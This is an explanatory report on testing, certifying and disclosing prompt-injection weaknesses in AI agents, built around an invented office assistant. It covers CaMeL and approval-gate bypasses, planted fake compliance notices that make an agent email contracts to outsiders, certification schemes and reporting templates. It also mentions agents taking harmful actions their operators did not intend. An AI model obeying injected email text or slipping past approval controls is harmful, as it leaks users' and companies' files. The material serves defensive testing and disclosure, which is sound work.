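Enforcement can be faulty even when the policy is right. Yin's gate looked for recipients in fields such as `recipient` and `to`, but AgentDojo's mail tool uses `recipients`, `cc` and `bcc`. The gate therefore never checked who an email was going to, and the results did not show this.

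Garby and colleagues found a subtler fault in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL labels a variable as secret when secret data causes the program to change it, but not when secret data causes the program to leave it unchanged. A program could set a variable to "rich", change it only if the customer's balance is low, and then email an outsider if the variable is still "rich". CaMeL would allow the email, which would reveal that the balance is high. An attacker can't write the plan directly, so they could exploit this only if the plan already had this form.

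A proof reduces the need for such tests only in the code it covers. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a compression program that had been proved correct in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. According to the passage quoted by jmason.ie (2026), 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the program's own code. The fuzzing found two bugs in code the proofs did not cover, including a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the software the program runs on.

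The proof checker can be wrong too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates a bug, since fixed, that made Lean accept a bogus proof. But according to the newsletter Computer Things, such bugs are much rarer than other causes of failure in verified code, such as proving the wrong property.

Finally, an attacker may get around the control, as the `ping` attack got around Claude Code's approval step. Adapting a design to a new setting can open similar gaps. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a "CaMeL-style" control on agents that work through a command line, and the control barely changed the attack success rate. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptation, but a deployer should ask which version of a design a vendor has built and what that version controls.

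### Does the model refuse, or does the system block?

If a tester sends the office assistant a malicious email and the model ignores it, the test gives evidence about the model but not the policy, because the result would be the same without the policy. To test the policy, the tester has to assume that the attack has already worked on the model. SC Media recommends simulating a model that follows the attacker's instructions and checking that the system still blocks the action.

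*Bounded Agents* (2026) tested its controls on AgentDojo by inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. The controls blocked the attacks in all four workplaces. For the office assistant, a tester would write the call that emails the contract to a stranger and pass it to the surrounding software as if the model had produced it. If the contract is sent, the control has failed, even if the model reliably refuses to send such emails.

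The same approach works for reading. SC Media's *What AI validation actually tests* advises testers to check, before the model sees the results, whether a search tool returns documents that the user isn't allowed to open. If the model declines to reveal such a document, testers may not notice that it should never have received it.

| | Testing the model | Testing the controls |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester does | Sends malicious text | Inserts the harmful tool call |
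| What counts as a pass | The model doesn't propose the action | The system blocks the action |
| What to vary | Wording, and repeated runs of each attack | Tools, arguments, data sources and routes |
| When to repeat it | After a change of model or prompt | After a change of policy, tools or enforcement code |

Repeating a test matters less for controls because a fixed rule, like Dijkstra's multiplier, always treats the same call the same way. Once the rule blocks a call, the tester can try a different one. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested a file-management agent's monitor with 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, and the monitor rejected all of them. The paper describes this as a check that the monitor works correctly, not as an estimate of how well it would resist new attacks.

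The monitor also prevented every deletion outside the permitted files in 1,350 trials. But attacks on files that the agent was allowed to delete succeeded in 31 of 42 trials. No rule prohibited those deletions, so the model's judgement was the only protection. The office assistant's testers should likewise concentrate their adaptive attacks on actions that the policy allows, such as sending a contract to an approved supplier.

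## What could a security certificate for an agent say?

Zhang and colleagues, who developed VeriGrey, suggest that organisations may start requiring certification "against prominent vulnerabilities" before they deploy an agent. Such certification would be a much narrower claim than saying the agent is secure.

A certificate of this kind for the office assistant might cover indirect prompt injection through email. The certifier would state that testers searched a defined version of the assistant for ways to make it leak company files and found none. An attacker might still get in with a stolen password or a kind of attack that nobody had described at the time of testing. Even for injection through email, the testers might have missed something. The certifier can make a stronger claim where a control outside the model blocks the harmful action, because the certifier can check the control itself.

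The certificate also has to cover the whole agent, because two skills that are harmless separately can leak a file together. Zhang and colleagues note that the existing scanners for OpenClaw skills assess each skill alone. Certifying skills one at a time would miss the same leaks.

### How much testing is enough?

The medical device scheme that Böhme describes left this question to the individual tester. The company he met sells security assessments to governments and industries. Its fuzzer looks for remotely exploitable flaws by sending a device altered network messages, without access to the device's code. The results count towards certification under IEC 62443-4-2, part of an international standard for the security of industrial control systems. Flaws in medical devices can be very dangerous. Böhme cites, for example, researchers who found ways to control when an implanted defibrillator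 shocks a patient.

The scheme also required the manufacturer to follow a secure development process and implement certain security functions properly. But two researchers could stop the fuzzing at very different points, and a hospital could not see that difference by comparing the certificates.

Böhme wants certification authorities to set measurable thresholds, but he says a threshold alone wouldn't have helped in this case, because the researchers had no statistical method for measuring residual risk during a campaign. One of the formulas he proposes estimates how far the chance of seeing something new would fall with more testing. In the office assistant's campaign, the chance that the next trial would produce a new sequence of tool calls was about 2%. Another 600 trials should lower it to about 0.7%, and another 1,800 or so should lower it to 0.1%. A scheme that required 0.1% would give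 every tester the same stopping rule, though only for campaigns that draw their attacks at random.

Health regulators' guidance on AI has a similar gap. According to *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*, it describes what makers must demonstrate but not how to test for it.

### What a Common Criteria certificate covers

Common Criteria, an international standard that governments use to certify products such as smart cards and firewalls, is more explicit about the depth of evaluation. The maker writes a "security target", which identifies the product version and configuration, the threats the product should resist, and the maker's assumptions about its surroundings. A laboratory evaluates the product against that document, and a national body issues the certificate.

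The evaluation is done at one of seven standard assurance levels. Each higher level requires the laboratory to examine the design more closely, and most also require it to try attacks that a stronger attacker could carry out. The laboratory rates an attacker's strength by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment an attack would need. The level describes how thorough the evaluation was, so a product with few security functions can have a high level.

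A certificate's assumptions can matter more than its level. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in 2002, under a set of requirements called the Controlled Access Protection Profile. The profile assumed a well-managed group of non-hostile users and covered only accidental or casual attempts to break in. A buyer who saw "level 4" and connected the computer to the internet was relying on protection the laboratory had not evaluated.

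An equivalent for the office assistant would require its developer to state who can write to the mailbox, and the laboratory to state how capable an attacker it imitated. Updates would be the hard part, because a security fix takes a product out of its evaluated configuration until the certifier has reviewed the change. A customer may therefore have to choose between the certified version and the repaired one. Customers of an agent would face that choice every time the provider replaced the model.

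### What European law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. It requires makers to put these products on the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, so a maker who tests properly, fixes what turns up and misses something can still comply. The Act also requires regular security tests, so makers can't comply by avoiding the search for flaws. As adopted, the Act requires makers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

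The phrase "known exploitable vulnerabilities" fits a specific bug better than it fits prompt injection. Agents that read strangers' email are known to be open to this class of attack. If the class itself counted as a known vulnerability, few such agents could be sold. If only specific attacks count, a developer could comply by blocking each reported email without fixing the weakness that made it work. The requirement depends on the developer's own risk assessment, which leaves room for an interpretation between these two. The Act may not apply to an office assistant that customers use purely as a web service.

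The EU's AI Act sets cybersecurity requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The office assistant probably isn't one, but could become one if an employer used it to rank applicants. Makers must ensure that high-risk systems are resilient to outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change the systems' use, outputs or performance. The Act lists several kinds of attack to address where appropriate, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. It doesn't specify how many attacks to try or what success rate is acceptable, so a tester would face the same question as Böhme's researchers.

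The EU has also postponed these duties for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those two, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. Some high-risk systems will need an assessment by an outside body before they can go on sale. The British Standards Institution (BSI) began piloting such assessments for biometric systems in October 2026, but until it is officially designated, it can only help makers prepare.

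The AI Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing. That requirement applies to the model, so a deployer can learn little from the tests about an agent's tools and permissions.

### AIUC-1, a scheme for agents

In the United States, CAISI launched a programme on agent standards in February 2026. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the programme develops voluntary guidelines to inform industry standards, supports open protocols that let agents work together, and funds research on how agents prove their identity. The programme also includes security evaluations that could help consumers compare products, but it is not a certification scheme.

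A private scheme called AIUC-1 already certifies agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched it in 2025. It has more than 50 controls, according to cybersecurity executive Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The controls cover security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society.

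Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, describes the process from the point of view of Schellman, the first firm that AIUC authorised to audit against the standard:

1. The company seeking certification and the assessors decide which agents to cover.
2. AIUC reviews the company's policies, documents and safeguards and looks for gaps.
3. AIUC helps the company close them.
4. AIUC tests the agent for failures such as prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls, hallucinations and harmful outputs.
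5. The auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard.

This usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC then issues the certificate. Schellman (2026) states that testing continues every quarter, and a full audit follows each year. Auditors examine production code, configuration and logs as well as paperwork, according to Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that qualified in November. Sensiba is one of a few firms with full accreditation, which AIUC granted after watching it audit a company that makes customer service agents.

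The scheme is gaining support from the accounting profession. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, has joined with AIUC to offer an assurance certification for AI systems and agents. The AICPA also governs SOC 2, a widely used type of report on how service companies protect customer data.

#### What a pass means

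People involved in the scheme describe a pass in broad terms. When the audit software company Fieldguide (2026) announced its certificate, AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani said that auditors could now certify agents as "safe to deploy". BSI's advertising page for the service, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, promises to help companies show that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough" for use in business. Zeltser reads a pass more narrowly, as useful evidence that someone tested controls specific to agents.

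The narrower reading fits the evidence better. UiPath, an automation company, received one certificate for a suite of at least three products after more than 2,000 test scenarios. If the testers had divided 2,000 scenarios evenly among three products and the five kinds of failure in Sigman's list, each product would have faced about 130 prompt injection tests. Even if every attack had failed and the tests had been independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be a little over 2%. The real division may have been quite different, but UiPath's announcement gives no breakdown, success rate or pass mark.

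Some controls don't require a test. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a requirement to "implement or document" guardrails against using the agent for cyberattacks. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and society.

Buyers also need to check that a certificate concerns security. ISO 42001, an international standard that companies often hold alongside AIUC-1, certifies how an organisation manages its AI, not how a particular agent behaves. BSI's new performance assessment does test finished applications, but for qualities such as correct answers and low toxicity. An office assistant could score very well on those qualities and still send a contract to a stranger.

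### What a defensible certificate needs

A certificate for the office assistant would need at least the following. The details are invented.

| Element | Possible wording for the office assistant |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Version 3.2, with a named model version, standard prompts, mail and file tools, and standard permissions |
| Threat model | An outsider who can email the employee, can practise on a copy of the product, and wants company files |
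| Classes tested | Indirect prompt injection through email text and attachments |
| Depth | Ten independent adaptive campaigns of up to 1,000 attempts each, by testers who found a planted flaw in nine of ten control runs |
| Pass threshold | No confirmed leak in any campaign |
| Exclusions | Stolen passwords, third-party skills, payment tools, and attacks that develop over several sessions |
| Expiry | Six months after the last campaign |
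| Grounds for withdrawal | A change of model, tools or permissions without a retest, or a confirmed leak that the developer doesn't repair within 14 days |

The scheme has to set the number of trials before testing starts. Suppose the assistant leaks a file in one attack out of 1,000, and the scheme allows no leaks. The assistant has a 90% chance of passing a test of 100 independent trials, a 55% chance with 600 and a 14% chance with 2,000. A developer who could choose the number of trials would have good reason to choose the fewest.

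Retakes cause a similar problem. With 600 trials per test, the same assistant has an 80% chance of passing at least one of two tests, even if the developer changes nothing in between. The certifier should disclose earlier failures and what the developer changed after each one.

Certifiers can borrow rules for expiry and withdrawal from ordinary product certification. According to AI CERTs, the American safety certifier UL issues three-year certificates for AI products, with a yearly visit to check that the product still complies. UL can suspend a certificate without notice after the product changes, and the maker must remove UL's mark if UL withdraws the certificate.

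Three years is too long for a claim about prompt injection to stay valid, because attackers improve even when the agent stays the same. Rehberger broke Claude Code's Auto Mode after 720 test runs had produced no successful attack. The six months in the table is a guess, since nobody has good data on how quickly such results go out of date. Quarterly tests like AIUC's make more sense than UL's annual visits, provided the testers write new attacks each time.

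Withdrawal also requires someone to report problems. A deployer who discovers a leak needs to know where to send the evidence, and if the certifier confirms the leak, other customers need to find out. A public register showing the current status of each certificate would serve both purposes better than a logo on the developer's website.

### Where to set the pass threshold

A threshold of no confirmed leaks may be too strict for some agents. In the competition with 272,000 attempts, attackers succeeded against each of the 13 models at least once. If certifiers test deeply and allow no successes, most agents that depend on the model's own resistance will probably fail. Lighter testing would let more of them pass, but the certificate would then mean little.

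Certifiers can avoid that choice by setting different standards for different actions. They could accept a low rate of successful attacks for minor, reversible actions, such as mislabelling an email. For irreversible actions, such as sending out a contract, they could require a control outside the model and test it by inserting the harmful tool call directly. A developer could meet that standard today, though the agent would be somewhat less useful.

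Deployers also have different amounts to lose. Let p be the probability that the assistant is unsafe, meaning that attacks succeed more often than the deployer can accept. Let R be the harm from releasing an unsafe assistant, divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. If the deployer releases the assistant, the expected cost is p × R. If the deployer delays, it is (1 − p) × 1. Releasing is cheaper when

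p < 1 / (1 + R).

The ratios below are again invented, for three companies that want to use the same assistant in the same configuration.

| What the company's drive holds | R | Release only if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| Published marketing material | 5 | 17% |
| Ordinary supplier contracts | 100 | 1% |
| Files on secret mergers | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Under Kaur's method, the office assistant's 600 clean trials lower the probability that attacks succeed 1% of the time rather than 0.5% from 50% to about 5%. That would be low enough for the first company but not for the other two. A deployer with good reason to start at 10% would end at a probability of about 0.5%, which is low enough for the supplier contracts but not for the merger files. These figures assume independent trials, so the real evidence is weaker.

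A certifier who issues a single "pass" for all three companies makes a decision that depends on costs only the companies know. Offering several levels of evaluation depth, as Common Criteria does, and letting each deployer choose the level its data requires would be more useful. Minimum requirements still make sense where a leak would harm people who had no say in the decision, such as the deployer's customers, because the deployer may leave their losses out of R.

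### Are certificates worth having?

Much of the criticism of AIUC-1 concerns financial incentives. AIUC writes the standard, helps companies prepare, runs the tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells insurance for certified agents. The company seeking the certificate chooses and pays its auditor. Zeltser cites another critic, Zack Korman, who argues that combining these roles creates conflicts of interest at every step. He compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when debt issuers paid the agencies that rated their debt, which contributed to inflated ratings.

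Some of the certified companies have other ties to the scheme. UiPath is a "Founding Technical Contributor" to the standard, and Fieldguide sells a platform that supports AIUC-1 audits. A buyer looking for an independent opinion should know about these ties. Neither shows that the tests were lenient, and people who write a standard for agents need to learn from people who build them.

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC loses money if a certified agent causes a loss. This argument is reasonable for the share of losses that AIUC itself bears, but AIUC has less reason to be strict if a partner insurer pays most of the claims. Claims also arrive long after the certification fee, and an insurer can protect itself with exclusions and limits that don't help a customer whose files have leaked.

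Developers may also prepare for the test and neglect everything else. A certificate based on a known list would have been misleading about OpenClaw, which resisted most malicious skills until VeriGrey rewrote them. AIUC draws its thousands of scenarios from real incidents, so they are realistic but start from attacks somebody has already used.

Supporters of certification can answer that many agents are still vulnerable to known attacks. A basic test would have exposed the flaw that let any member of a group chat give OpenClaw instructions, and a developer who needed the certificate would have had to fix it. AIUC's process includes a stage for such repairs, which is probably its most useful part. But AIUC then judges an agent it has helped to repair. For this reason, ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for accredited product certifiers, bars them from offering consultancy to their clients.

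Most buyers also can't attack an agent themselves, so without a certificate they would have only the vendor's word. According to Fortune (2025), the investor Nat Friedman became interested in insurance for AI after running GitHub, where customers were wary of adopting its coding assistant because of the legal risks. In a survey that BSI cites, 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation validated them. BSI sells such validation, but the demand is plausible. The finding also supports the critics, because people may trust a certified product more without checking what the certificate covers.

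AIUC-1 is too new for a record of incidents to settle the dispute. For a more direct check, testers with no financial tie to AIUC could now attack a random sample of certified agents and similar uncertified agents, then publish their success rate against each group. If the certified agents were no harder to attack, buyers would know to ignore the certificate.

Until someone does this, the certificate is most useful as a reason to ask for the evidence behind it. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the results of the latest quarterly test. If the vendor of the office assistant can't say which model version the testers attacked, the buyer should assume the certificate doesn't cover the version on sale.

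## How should results be reported to developers and deployers?

A deployer who asks for the evidence behind a certificate could receive the testers' complete log, with the email, tool calls and verdict from each of 600 tests. The developer's engineers would find this useful, but the deployer's security manager would still not know which tools the testers skipped or which settings must stay on.

The two readers have different decisions to make. The developer has to reproduce a leak, find its cause and repair it. The deployer has to decide whether to use the assistant and, if so, with which data and permissions. Each needs a separate document:

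| | Developer, for each finding | Deployer, for the whole campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Exact configuration and starting state | Versions, tools and permissions the testers covered, and those they didn't |
| Attack | Full text and steps to reproduce it | The attacker's access, skill and number of attempts |
| Result | Trace of tool calls and the judge's evidence | Results for each type of harm, with upper bounds |
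| Assessment | Likely cause and severity | Known weaknesses that remain open |
| Follow-up | Repair and retest results | Required settings, and changes that void the results |

Most official guidance on reporting was written for tests other than security tests of agents. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, leaves out attack testing, agent evaluations and the interpretation of results. For agents, it refers readers to several other documents, including a NIST draft. That draft, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces, covers agents and reporting, but it deals with automated benchmarks. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the draft advises evaluators to quantify their uncertainty and not to generalise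 beyond what the benchmark was meant to measure.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the Canadian government department ISED, comes closer to what a report on an attack campaign needs. It recommends that evaluators share at least the test's purpose, method and configuration, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. It also recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers. Deployers don't fit neatly into any of these groups. They need to know more than the public about a weakness in a product they use, but they can usually protect themselves without the text of the attack.

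### When attack success rates are comparable

A deployer choosing between two assistants will probably compare their attack success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues say this comparison requires that the rates estimate the same quantity and that each test measure that quantity validly. A medical trial that compared three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another would fail the first condition, however many patients it had.

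They found such a mismatch in a study of jailbreaks on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival called GCG. GCG spent 500 steps refining a string of characters to add to each harmful request, and the researchers then collected one response. The study's own method left the request unchanged and varied the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. It used 49 combinations of settings and collected eight responses with each, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge assessed only that one.

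The 89% is therefore roughly the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses was harmful, while the 31% is based on only one response per request. Much of the gap could come from the number of tries. A fairer comparison would count GCG as successful if any of 392 strings from its search worked.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much repetition could achieve without a jailbreak. They sent 160 requests from another study to a smaller Llama 2 model, collecting 50 responses to each with the randomness turned up. At least one response counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original study had scored 88% with about as many tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but the jailbreak may have added very little beyond repetition.

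Reported attack success rates for agents can differ simply because the tests allowed different numbers of attempts. Suppose one vendor reports that 2% of attacks on its assistant succeed, and another reports that attackers achieve 26% of their goals. If the first vendor allowed one attempt per goal and the second allowed 15, the assistants could be equally secure, because 15 independent attempts with a 2% chance each have a 26% chance of at least one success.

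Two rates can also fail the second condition. The 160 requests were supposed to violate AI companies' rules, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests in the "political activities" category clearly broke OpenAI's policy. A model that answered the other nine would look dangerous without having done much wrong. An agent test has the same fault if it counts sending a public brochure to a stranger as a leak. Judges can also make different errors on different systems, so using the same judge for both assistants doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

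Before comparing two rates, a deployer should therefore check that both tests used the same attack goals, number of attempts and definition of success, and gave the attacker the same knowledge. Many published papers don't give enough information for this check. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the released code. Testers who record every attempt can recalculate the rate in whatever form a comparison needs.

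### Kaur's reporting template

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields, which testers would fill in separately for each model and each type of harm. These are the main ones, completed for the office assistant:

| Field | Office assistant |
|---|---|
| Harm and threat model | A company file reaches an outsider who can send the employee email |
| Procedure | Fixed attack templates |
| Trial unit | One email to a freshly reset assistant |
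| Trials and successes | 600 and 0 |
| Trials per template | 25 |
| Correlation within a template | 0.1, estimated from an earlier version |
| Effective trials | About 176 |
| Upper bound if trials are independent | 0.5% |
| Upper bound allowing for correlation | 1.0% |
| How often the testers find a known flaw | Not measured |
| How often they break into an acceptable agent | Not measured |
| Success rate of new kinds of attack | Not measured |
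| Strongest claim the results support | A twofold shift in the odds towards a 0.5% success rate and away from 1% |

The trial unit comes early because the other numbers depend on it. For example, if the 600 emails had been one adaptive campaign, they would count as one trial.

Kaur asks for both upper bounds. Testers shouldn't calculate the second by putting the 176 effective trials into the formula for the first, because that formula requires a whole number of independent trials.

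The last row comes from Kaur's "claims ladder", which lists how many clean trials each claim needs. If the unacceptable success rate is 1%, the office assistant's 600 trials would, if independent, support a claim of a tenfold shift in the odds. With a correlation of 0.1, the shift is only about fourfold, so the strongest claim they support is twofold. If the unacceptable rate is 0.1%, even 600 independent trials support only the upper bound. Kaur wants testers in that position to publish the bound instead of announcing that they observed no harmful outputs.

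The template also has fields that testers should complete before the campaign, including the smallest difference they want to be able to detect. If they filled these in afterwards, they could choose a standard that the results already meet.

Kaur acknowledges that some fields are hard to fill in, especially how often a team breaks into an acceptable agent, and suggests giving an upper limit when there is no good estimate. Few deployers will want all 22 fields, so the complete template probably belongs in an appendix. But "not measured" is a useful entry even for a non-specialist, who can ask the vendor why.

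Published reports have fallen well short of this. In a preliminary review, Kaur examined nine public documents about models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, dated 2023 to 2025. The documents gave an exact numerator and denominator for only one yes-or-no harm rate, presumably the Claude 2 figure of four prompts out of 328. None gave the correlation between trials. Developers now more often report how many attempts an attacker had, so a review of the 2026 reports might find more complete results.

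A success rate reported without the number of trials doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A 2% rate could mean one success in 50 trials or 20 in 1,000. If the trials are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 11% in the first case and from 1.2% to 3.1% in the second.

### A report for the deployer

The office assistant's developer could summarise the campaign as "no vulnerabilities found". This is true of the campaign, but most readers will take it as a statement about the assistant. A developer who had sent one email could write the same thing, and so could one whose judge had missed every leak. A more useful statement, with some invented details, would be:

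> In October 2026, the developer's own testers sent version 3.2 of the assistant 600 malicious emails, using 24 fixed templates 25 times each. No marked company file reached an outside address. In 14 trials, the assistant asked for permission to send one, and the test program refused. If the trials were independent, the average success rate of these templates would be below 0.5%, with 95% confidence. Trials of the same template tend to have the same result, and allowing for this raises the limit to about 1.0%. Nobody revised the attacks in response to the assistant's behaviour, so neither limit applies to an attacker who does. The testers did not test calendar or payment tools, third-party skills, or memory that lasts between sessions.

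The 14 requests for permission are probably the most useful detail for a deployer. An employee who approved them without reading them would have leaked a file in 2.3% of the trials, more than twice the higher limit. A company that doubts its employees will read such requests could block the assistant from sending any files outside the company.

The word "average" also needs to stay in, because a single template could work much more often than either limit suggests.

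The rest of the deployer's report could fit in a short table:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker | An outsider who can email the employee but can't see the assistant's responses |
| Company files sent or shared outside | 0 of 600 trials |
| File contents or private messages retyped in an email | Not checked |
| Files deleted or changed | Not checked |
| Required settings | Employee approval for every file that leaves the company |
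| Known open weaknesses | Summaries can repeat false claims from an email, such as a supplier's new bank details |
| Changes that void the results | A new model version, edited prompts, added tools or skills, or wider permissions |

The total of zero would hide the fact that the judge looked only for a marked document. Separate rows for each type of harm make this gap visible. A law firm might then decide to wait for another test, since a paragraph retyped from a client's file could be as damaging as the file itself.

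### A finding for the developer

The approval setting in that report has a history. Suppose the testers had found a leak in version 3.1, in which a fake compliance notice got the assistant to email out a contract. Their finding, also invented, might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | A stranger's email can make the assistant send out a contract without the employee's approval |
| Configuration | Version 3.1, with the exact model version, standard prompts, mail and file tools, standard permissions and an empty memory |
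| Steps to reproduce | Reset the test mailbox, deliver the attached notice, and ask the assistant to summarise the morning's mail |
| Tool calls | `list_messages`; `read_message`; `search_drive` for "latest contract"; `send_message` to an outside address, with the contract attached |
| Judge's evidence | The mail server's log shows the message leaving, and its attachment is identical to the marked contract |
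| Frequency | 3 of 10 replays, and 0 of 10 control runs without the planted paragraph |
| Likely cause | The approval rule covers the file-sharing tool but not email attachments |
| Severity | High: any stranger can try it, it exposes every file the employee can open, and nobody can recall the email |
| Repair | Version 3.2 applies the approval rule to attachments |
| Retest | Original notice: 0 leaks in 30 runs. Twenty variants: 0 leaks in 100 runs. Harmful call inserted directly: blocked with the address in `to`, `cc` or `bcc`. Ordinary tasks: 40 of 40 completed |
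| Still to do | An adaptive search against version 3.2 |

The trace of tool calls helps an engineer find the cause. It shows that the agent sent the contract through the mail tool, which points to the approval rule. Without the trace, the developer might have added a filter for fake compliance notices, and an attacker could have exploited the same gap with a forged reply from a colleague.

The model is as easy to fool after the repair as it was before, and the assistant still sometimes tries to send the contract. The deployer's report therefore lists approval as a required setting, since a customer who turned it off to save time would bring the flaw back.

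### Who should hear about a flaw first?

Whoever can fix the flaw usually needs to know first. For the attachment leak, that is the assistant's developer. But if the notice also fools the same model in other companies' agents, the model's provider needs to know. If the flaw is in a connected tool, the tool's vendor does.

The security firm Novee had to contact several companies about five flaws it presented in August 2026: three in Claude Code and one each in Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026) reports that all five were in the software around the models. The Gemini CLI flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. An attacker could have used it to change the agent's source code, and the altered version could then have spread to the organisations that used the agent. The vendors fixed all five flaws before Novee published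 them.

Other researchers may not know where to send a report or what to put in it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that their forms had between seven and 53 fields. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version, the reporter's location and how the reporter accessed the model, such as through a website or another company's product. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box.

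Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw. A researcher whose attack works on five companies' models may have to fill in five forms, and a company the researcher leaves out may never hear of the flaw. Longpre and colleagues built a system, FLARE-AI, that requires six fields and can send one report to every developer, coordinating body and database the researcher selects. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a similar idea, in which organisations subscribe to reports about a particular model or type of harm.

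Attackers could target a shared system for its reports of unrepaired flaws. FLARE-AI therefore doesn't store reports centrally, though each recipient still has to protect its own copy. FLARE-AI's developers have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

Developers can act on a report only if it reaches someone who reads it. In May 2026, a researcher found cloud access keys belonging to CISA, the US cyber security agency, in a public code repository. Nine notification emails went unanswered, and CISA learned of the problem when a reporter asked about it. Two months later, CISA and four partner agencies published a guide for software suppliers on handling reports of security flaws. According to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026), the guide advises suppliers to keep these reports separate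 from customer support, reply within two or three business days, and promise not to pursue researchers who act in good faith.

### How deployers learn of flaws after release

If the office assistant runs on the developer's servers, the developer can fix the attachment leak without customers noticing. Customers still need to know about the leak, because someone may already have exploited it. A company that ran version 3.1 should search its outgoing mail for contracts that no employee meant to send.

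The CISA guide advises suppliers against fixing flaws of this kind silently. According to Help Net Security, it recommends that they publish advisories in a standard machine-readable format and get CVE numbers even for flaws they found themselves. *What OpenClaw reveals about agentic AI security risks* (Ristig and Hill, 2026) counts more than 255 advisories for OpenClaw alone. A deployer can automatically pick out the relevant advisories only if it keeps a record of which agents, versions and tools it uses.

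CVE numbers suit the attachment leak, which has a specific cause in one version and a repair in the next. It is less clear what should get a number when a model sometimes obeys a new style of fake notice, since the weakness may affect many products and there may be no update that removes it completely. For weaknesses in a model, a list of open problems that the developer keeps up to date may be more practical. An official at CISA, which runs the branch that coordinates disclosures for the CVE programme, said in April that AI companies should be better represented in the programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

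Disclosures of incidents involving agents have been slow and incomplete. Manifold, which sells security for AI systems, examined 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions their operators hadn't intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 12% of the disclosures gave the exact model and version, and 24% fully explained the cause. A deployer who doesn't know which version was involved can't tell whether its own agent is at risk. Manifold's list leaves out incidents that never became public.

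Contracts can require better notice of incidents. Participants in a NIST workshop in May called for stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendors' responsibilities, according to Executive Gov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. In October, NIST and two other US agencies published voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says that an action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, because an attacker directed it. A customer whose contract used that definition might not be told if a hijacked agent emailed out one of its contracts, so the notification clause should cover hijacked agents as well.

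### How much should be published?

Publishing an attack helps other developers test their agents and lets outsiders check the result, but it also gives attackers a working tool. For ordinary software, a patch limits the damage by protecting everyone who installs it. A prompt injection can remain useful for longer because the same text may also work on other companies' agents, as attacks on the most robust model in Gray Swan's competition often did.

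Keeping an attack secret may not keep it from attackers, though. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how the security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a serious flaw in an online shop and learned that ten people had reported it in the previous six weeks. Anand also used a language model to turn a published software patch into a working attack in half an hour. If the office assistant's code were public, the change to its approval rule would reveal the attachment leak to anyone who looked. The developer should therefore send customers the warning and the repair at the same time.

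The warning doesn't need to include the attack. It could state that an email from any stranger can make version 3.1 send out files without approval, and tell customers to install version 3.2, keep approval switched on and check their outgoing mail. This would help an attacker far less than a notice that included the tested attack would.

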